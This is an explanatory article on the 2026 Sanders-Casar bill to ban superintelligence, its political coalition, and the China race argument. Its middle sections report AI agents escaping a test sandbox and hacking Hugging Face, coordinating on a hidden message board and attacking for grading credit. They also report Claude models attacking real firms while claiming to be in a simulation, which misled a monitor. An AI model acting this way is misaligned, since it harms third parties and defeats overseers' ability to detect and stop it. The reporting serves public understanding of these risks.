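The coalition also has money. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all had Senate races in 2026. The industry's super PAC spent about as much against Bores alone. After the election the institute declared that the pro-human movement "is winning", but its effect on the results is as hard to measure as that of Casar's AI populism.

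Passing a law is harder than blocking one because supporters have to agree on a text. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged the two men's policy proposals to be "far apart". Even Sanders's own side was reluctant to follow him. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported his call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

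Besides agreeing on what they oppose, the coalition's members support a long list of domestic rules, including safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for developers. They also endorsed, at least in spirit, a prohibition on superintelligence. But they agree most firmly on measures that would not stop the arms race, and they disagree about China, which any plan to end the race must address.

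The industry and its allies in Congress could therefore divide the coalition by offering parents a good child-safety law in return for a weak law on everything else. Garcia had rejected such a bargain before the assembly, saying of the parents of social media victims, "we don't trade lives".

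## Why did the call come in September 2026?

Casar spoke eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta soon reported break-ins of their own, and more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Three days before the assembly, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. Sanders had been warning against a race to superintelligence since the spring, but by September he and Casar could cite evidence from the companies themselves.

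### OpenAI's agents break out

The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, which companies run to learn how well a model can attack computer systems. The companies typically hide a piece of information on a machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They switch off some of the usual safeguards because those would mask what the model can do. Many of these tests take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no internet access.

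OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several of its models had escaped their test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw to get online. The models had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public five days earlier, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

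OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The models were working as agents, each carrying out a long task by itself, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But from May, agents left notes for one another in an internal software service, using it as a message board. By July they were dividing up the work, and some described themselves as a "swarm".

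One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical."

Much of the cheating could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the grading software would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this.

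OpenAI also missed early warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board, but the agents had made a new board by 8 July. They eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led staff to discover what was happening.

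OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of its latest models' training and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

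### An open door at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models could get online without breaking out of anything.

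They reacted differently to signs that they had reached real systems:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional one in the exercise. It attacked anyway.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious software to a public library used by programmers, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.
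- **An internal research model** stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later re-ran the model from earlier points in the attack, and it usually carried on, so the restraint may have been luck.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It changed its mind on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which identified two faults in the models. They would recklessly do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and their reasoning was biased, so they explained away evidence that the systems were real.

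Researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through its attack and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real target made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent.

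Anthropic also now considers one of its own decisions about Mythos 5 a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable, safety tests showed only a small difference, and Anthropic chose the more usable one. Anthropic does not blame competition for the choice, but a company racing its rivals has an obvious reason to favour the model that customers will like better.

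Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* said a misconfiguration by Irregular had let the Muse Spark model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's security. According to IBM, Irregular said the incident was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them only on 18 September, three days after the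 assembly, so they played no part in Casar's call.

### Did the models escape human control?

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged "instances of their AI escaping human control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

It is a fair description of what happened at OpenAI. The models got through a barrier the company had built to contain them, no human told them to attack Hugging Face, and the new message board ran for 11 days before the alert. But people could still stop them. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems, and OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI's models therefore did not fit Casar's description of superintelligence as AI that humans can no longer turn off.

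The phrase is misleading for Anthropic and Meta, whose models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes the same distinction. Anthropic had also told its models to attack a target without specifying which systems were off limits, so the models did not defy an instruction to leave other companies alone. It is more accurate to say that the companies lost track of their models. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, and the company did not notice the break-ins until months after the first one.

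Having internet access does not excuse what the models did with it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. In that case the testers had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a letter to Meta, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, also rejected the excuse. She called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, 2026).

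Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide their actions, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals beyond their tasks. This matters because the most dangerous kind of AI would have aims of its own and conceal them until nobody could stop it. Recklessness is easier to detect than hidden aims, and Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the faults it found.

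Two of its results are less reassuring. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The model's claims to be in a simulation also misled the AI system that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour. That system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read those claims, and about half when researchers removed them. A model can therefore evade oversight without trying to hide, if it has first reasoned its way to a false account of what it is doing.

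Anthropic's findings also apply only to Claude. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some put their own tasks aside to help the group.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

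They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", which would make recursive self-improvement possible. Progress might then move too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories made a modest request. They wanted the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, called the request vague. Still, asking for the means makes sense for companies that do not trust one another. In June, Anthropic had become the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that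 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code.

The statement gave politicians outside the party's left a milder position to support. Josh Gottheimer, a centrist Democrat from New Jersey, endorsed it on 4 August and cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as evidence for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

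### Casar writes to the companies

On 10 August, Casar led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked for the incident logs, which record in detail what the models had done. They also asked Anthropic how often in the past year its models had acted outside their authorised environment during internal use, whom it had told, and which of its own systems a compromised model could reach.

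Casar sent his request for hearings to Speaker Johnson the same day. In the letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) described the incidents as a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned that hospitals and banks could be at risk. They wanted testimony from independent experts and, under oath, from the chief executives. All 19 signers were Democrats, so Johnson could ignore them without much political damage. Days before the assembly, Johnson was still arguing that companies, not Congress, should police AI safety, NPR reported.

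Both companies answered Casar, but neither released the logs. On 2 September he called their responses "insufficient", according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He said Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions and OpenAI's investigation was too narrow. He gave the companies until 15 September, which turned out to be the day of his speech. He could not enforce the deadline, because members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas.

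Casar's criticism was somewhat harsh on OpenAI, which had published a long technical report a week earlier and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate independently. Anthropic had a reason to withhold some records, since they could expose the organisations its models had attacked. But later events supported his demand for more openness. A week after his reply, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and withdrew its earlier explanation of the others. Google, which Casar had not written to, was keeping quiet about three break-ins.

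Sanders convened a Senate briefing on AI during this period. He and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. By then, Anthropic had called for a way to pause and employees of several companies had signed the July statement. The most dramatic warnings came later, in the 12 days before the assembly.

### A resignation and two chief executives

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he also said senior people in the industry expressed more fear in private than to the press.

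The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. A week after resigning, Coxon was due to speak at an event where Casar and Sanders had a proposal for dealing with the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this more shocking than the resignation because Hubinger was still working at Anthropic. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, with no past cases to check it against. Even if the figure was wrong, Casar could still point out that someone who believed it was helping to build the technology.

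Amodei himself called for a slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

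Amodei had seen little sense in a pause when the Future of Life Institute asked for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.
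- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would make its conduct easier to check but not necessarily slow the company down. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Casar wanted a legal ban on superintelligence and a pause until a regulator was ready, so Amodei agreed with him much more about the problem than about the solution.

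Sam Altman of OpenAI backed a voluntary slowdown too, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) presented the two rivals as making the same appeal. Trump and Johnson rejected it that weekend, both citing China. By the time Casar spoke, the heads of two leading labs were more willing to slow the race than the president or the Speaker.

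### Who gains from the warnings?

The charge that such warnings are advertising also applies to the incident reports, since a model that can break into other companies may impress customers and investors. After Anthropic's first disclosure, Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, joked that the company was boasting of being better than OpenAI: "We got 3." A colleague thought it was unclear whether the models were escaping on their own, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. That doubt was reasonable for Anthropic's cases, where the connection was open, but not for OpenAI's.

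Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

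Self-interest is harder to rule out for the chief executives, because a slowdown could benefit them. If every company has to slow down at once, the leaders will probably stay ahead, and a rich company can meet heavy safety requirements more easily than a new competitor can. Critics call this regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges the accusation, and he also argues that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the rules, but a weaker reason to reject rules altogether. They would also be unlikely to write a bill like Casar's, which would ban what some of them are trying to build.

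The incidents are also real, whatever the companies hoped to gain by reporting them. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and OpenAI says its response delayed its research at significant cost. Google had three break-ins it could have publicized, but it knew about them for about seven weeks without telling the public.

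## What would the Sanders-Casar bill do?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, along with any AI that has one of six warning signs. Read literally, the list of warning signs would also make today's leading models illegal. The bill would pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could lose the right to do business, and the people responsible could spend up to 20 years in prison.

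Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and the Senate version is S. 5493. One of the closest readings of it is *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill is broad enough that several House committees could claim it. Judiciary handles criminal penalties, Foreign Affairs handles export controls, and Oversight and Government Reform handles the organisation of the executive branch. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to introduce it again, which would let them fix some of the problems in its wording.

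### Two tests for superintelligence

The sponsors appear to have narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the version they introduced three weeks later. A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests:

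- It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Dropping the word "match" matters because the earlier wording would also have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers define as AI that roughly equals people at most mental work. The newer wording permits AGI, at least under this part of the bill. But AI that matches people is hard to separate from AI that exceeds them, because a model that equals a skilled person and works a hundred times faster can do things no person could.

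An earlier Senate bill, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defined superintelligence more narrowly. Under its text, given in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a system had to have every characteristic on a list to count as superintelligence. The list included long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, superhuman performance is enough by itself.

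Under the performance test, the bill would ban a superintelligence even if it obeyed its owner perfectly, although Casar argues publicly that nobody could control one. The controllable superintelligence that Microsoft hopes to build would be illegal if it beat people at most tasks. A company could not avoid the ban by arguing that its own superintelligence is safe.

The bill is also stricter than the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which asked for an open-ended pause. The bill's ban would end only if a later Congress repealed it.

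Some who do not support the bill take the risk seriously, so Casar cannot dismiss them as friends of the industry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports a federal AI agency, which he recommended to the Senate in 2023. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants Trump and Xi to end the race through an enforceable deal. He declined to endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

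Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The bill would probably not affect a program that only reads mammograms. But scientists also use general models, which the bill would hold back, so Castro is right that it would have a downside.

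A harder problem is that nobody can tell whether a model will be superintelligent before building it. Developers can predict roughly how much a larger training run will improve a model's average performance, but they often discover particular abilities only when they test the finished model. A developer could therefore commit the crime of building superintelligence before knowing it had done so.

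Sanders and Casar do not seem to have answered this objection. A petition for their bill, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He says that laws often regulate categories that experts have to interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

Yampolskiy is right about the law. American drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective, and experts at the Food and Drug Administration decide what that means in each case. But a drug company gets that decision before it sells the drug, while an AI developer might first learn from a prosecutor that its model was superintelligent. The bill addresses this, in effect, by making it illegal to get close to superintelligence.

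### Six warning signs

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one such characteristic, and the deployment ban would cover a company's internal use.

The bill lists six. Press reports and the sponsors' own announcement name these abilities:

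- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
- subverting commands to shut down.

The last comes from the announcement of 3 September, so its final wording may differ.

These abilities reasonably reflect what people worry about. A model that can automate AI research could start recursive self-improvement, and one that can deceive its developers or resist shutdown would be difficult to stop. Leading companies already test for several of these abilities. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their technology became too dangerous, and a similar 2023 promise by Anthropic. Having made these promises, the companies cannot easily claim that nobody can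 measure the danger.

The bill appears to treat each ability as either present or absent, whereas company tests usually measure how much of an ability a model has, and the safeguards get stronger as the ability grows. Almost any chatbot can give someone with no scientific training a little help with chemistry, and a model that bluffs at poker is deceiving humans. A prosecutor would presumably ignore both cases, but a criminal law shouldn't depend on prosecutors doing so.

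The phrase "could lead to" adds to the problem. If the six abilities are only examples, a developer would have to guess which others count. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning of what it forbids.

The word "possess" also widens the ban well beyond the AI companies. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these abilities would possess it, including a university studying how to make it safe. US law on biological weapons deals with a similar problem by exempting protective and genuine research. An AI ban needs such an exemption too, because researchers cannot learn to prevent deception in AI without access to models that deceive.

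### What would stop, and for how long

The pause would cover the development of "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by the amount of computation used to train a system. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

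An AI company can now do that much arithmetic fairly quickly. A leading AI chip from 2022 can realistically perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach it in under three days. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice the threshold. The pause would therefore apply to nearly every serious attempt to build a frontier model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill set its threshold ten times higher.

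With a fixed threshold, a company can calculate before training a model whether the law applies. But the threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. A model below the threshold in 2028 could be more capable than one above it today. The list of warning signs would cover some of these models, since it does not appear to depend on how much computation went into them.

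The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because it has no fixed end date, critics can fairly say it might last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for example, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republicans who wanted to weaken the bureau had blocked his nomination. "Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, since large government departments almost always have vacancies.

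A president who opposes the pause could instead end it quickly by setting up a weak regulator. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and he would choose the secretary who wrote the rules. He could staff the department with people from the industry and have them issue weak rules. The staffing condition would give him a reason to set up a regulator, but not to make it effective.

Neither sponsor seems to have replied to the complaint about the missing deadline. The sponsors could improve the bill by replacing "fully staffed" with a minimum number of qualified inspectors and by stating what the rules must contain. Adding only a deadline would be worse, because companies could wait for it to expire while their allies in Congress delayed the department's funding.

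### A licensing system for AI

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, or formal permission to operate, from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. An expert board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

The plan and the approval resemble the traditional American system for nuclear power stations, in which a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. This comparison is closer than Casar's comparison with bombs. Nuclear law bans private companies from making weapons but licenses them to generate electricity, and the bill similarly bans superintelligence and licenses less powerful AI.

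The summer's break-ins all happened while companies or their contractors were running tests, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented them. The department's other powers are more relevant. It would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems in May might have asked why its agents were leaving one another messages.

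Removing an ability from a model is hard. Developers can train the model to refuse requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training can bring the ability back. Destroying a model means deleting every copy of its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. This is possible while the weights are on a few secure servers, but not after thousands of people have downloaded them. The department would therefore have much more power over companies that keep their models private than over those that publish them.

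It would also have to hire researchers who could judge the plans, and the pause could not end until it had hired enough of them. AI companies pay these same researchers many times a government salary.

### Penalties, compared with weapons law

The "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company, revoke its charter and permanently end its business, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. This penalty and the prison terms would also apply to attempts to break or evade the law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind.

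Casar is right that the prohibition itself follows nuclear law. US laws on all three kinds of weapon of mass destruction make it a crime to develop or possess one, even if nobody uses it. The details are less similar:

| Law | State of mind required | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Biological weapons | Knowing | Any term up to life |
| Chemical weapons | Knowing | Any term up to life, or death if someone dies |
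| Sanders-Casar bill | Reckless is enough | Up to 20 years |

The bill's 20-year maximum matches the limit for helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme, and for wilfully violating export controls.

The more important difference is the state of mind required for guilt. Reason objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. An engineer who saw test results suggesting that a model could automate AI research, and kept training it without finding out more, could be guilty without being sure that the model had that ability.

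The lower standard makes sense because AI developers, unlike people who build an atomic bomb, often do not know what they have built until they test it. If the law required knowledge, a company could protect itself by not testing. Recklessness covers a company that deliberately avoids finding out. But it is a poor standard when the list of illegal abilities is vague, because almost everyone at a frontier lab knows there is a risk that the next model will have one of them. The standard would be fairer if the bill stated what level of each ability was illegal.

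The corporate death penalty also has a weaker basis in nuclear law than Casar suggested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a company's licence, which ends its nuclear work but leaves the rest of the company alone. Banking is a better precedent, because federal regulators can revoke a national bank's charter after a money laundering conviction, and bankers also call this a death penalty. For a company such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, it matters a great deal whether the government could dissolve the whole corporation or only close its AI business.

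Nuclear law reserves atomic weapons for the federal government, whereas the sponsors' summary of the bill applies the ban on superintelligence to any "person or entity". American courts normally assume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress makes clear that it does. If "entity" does not include it either, the Pentagon could still build superintelligence, and governments would keep competing after companies had stopped. The bill therefore needs to name federal agencies explicitly.

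### Export controls and talks abroad

Casar told CNBC, in a clip archived by Grabien, that the export controls would cover both hardware and knowledge. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Controlling knowledge has a precedent in nuclear rules, which require Americans to get government permission before sharing certain reactor technology or expertise with foreigners.

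Knowledge is much harder to control in AI. Researchers publish many of their methods, and export law generally exempts published information. Explaining technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, and American AI labs employ many people from abroad. Strict controls would disrupt the labs and could make it difficult for scientists from different countries to discuss safety, while loose controls would not cover most of what a foreign competitor needs to know.

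The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. A 1978 law used similar language to commit the United States to seeking stronger international controls on nuclear material. Congress can tell officials to pursue an agreement, but it cannot force the president to make a serious offer or a foreign government to accept one.

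The American ban and pause would not wait for these talks. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concern of people who would accept a binding pause if China had one too.

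### Would the bill ban Astra?

OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, is a useful test case for the bill. OpenAI released it the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as AGI, Axios reported. The current version, GPT-6.2 Astra, dates from mid-November.

Astra is probably not superintelligence under the bill, but the wording leaves room for doubt. If "human cognitive performance" means that of an average adult, Astra may already be better at most mental tasks done on a computer. If it means the performance of the best experts, Astra has not clearly passed them in most fields. The answer also depends on how a court would count "domains", since Astra could be ahead of people in every branch of mathematics but behind them in every childcare job. Under the 3 September wording, Brockman's claim would have been strong evidence against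 his company, because AGI by definition matches human performance.

Nothing public suggests that Astra could destroy or disempower humanity. Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet was a forecast about more capable systems.

Astra almost certainly has at least one of the bill's warning signs. Sanders and Casar wrote in their September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, and Reason's main criticism is that current models already have them. Reason also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Astra competes directly with those models and is probably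 similar.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that "automate" means doing the whole research process without people, rather than just helping with it, and courts tend to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They could also argue that Astra's safeguards stop the public from using it to hack, but the research trait concerns what a model has the "capacity" to do, and safeguards do not remove a capacity. It would be even harder to argue that Astra cannot deceive anyone.

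The pause would apply to OpenAI's Astra, which must be well above the threshold of 10^25 operations, although OpenAI doesn't publish the figure. OpenAI would have to stop developing a more advanced successor. It is less clear whether OpenAI could keep selling Astra during the pause, which the sponsors describe as a halt to development.

The pause would hardly matter, though, if the warning signs had already made Astra illegal. The Constitution would protect OpenAI from punishment for developing it before the law took effect, but not for possessing it afterwards. A business that ran its customer service on Astra might be guilty of deploying it.

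Reason's criticism of the text is therefore correct, and the bill contains a contradiction. If every frontier model has at least one warning sign, the department will have almost no advanced AI to license. The sponsors may intend companies to remove the dangerous abilities under supervision and then apply for a charter, which would explain why the department has that power. In that case the bill needs a transition period in which a company can keep a model while removing those abilities. Otherwise OpenAI would have to delete Astra on the day the bill became law.

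The sponsors may instead want to ban the current models. When they announced the bill, Casar said Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and he described existing models as too powerful for anyone to control properly. That position would be consistent, but much more radical than a pause, and it would affect the many people who use these models at work. Neither he nor Sanders seems to have replied to Reason or explained which of the two they mean.

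In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win Republican support. Asked how it would work, he pointed back to the larger bill, which uses that term once and never defines it. AI already helps to write the code for its successors, so a narrower ban would still have to specify how much of that work a company may hand over to AI before committing a crime.

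## Would stopping hand the lead to China?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it halted for long. Speaker Johnson and President Trump rejected a slowdown for that reason on the weekend before the assembly. Casar answers that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Which side is right depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much the two governments trust each other and whether China is racing at all.

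### The case against stopping alone

Johnson told CNN that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to NPR. He said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." He repeated the objection on the day of the assembly, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins."

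Both men accepted a need for "guardrails", as ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported, though neither said what these should be. Johnson specifically wanted to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

The argument behind these remarks is better than the slogans suggest. If only American companies stop, Chinese ones will reach the frontier and pass it. If their systems then begin recursive self-improvement, the United States might never catch up. China's government could use that lead for weapons, cyberattacks and economic pressure, and keep it for decades. The danger Casar fears would remain, because a superintelligence built in China could escape human control as easily as an American one. Americans would have given up their influence over the technology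 for little gain in safety.

A country can regulate AI without falling behind, contrary to a looser version of the argument. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many AI services to the public. Those rules are mostly about political content, but they do burden Chinese companies, which have still narrowed the gap with American ones.

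Johnson's argument also counts against his own alternative of letting companies police themselves. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, just as a country does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. With illustrative numbers, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab may use for research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If one lab adopts the slower pace by itself, its rivals slow down only part of the way and much of the benefit is lost. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the difference between the outcomes matters more than the exact figures.

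### Why the race might have no winner

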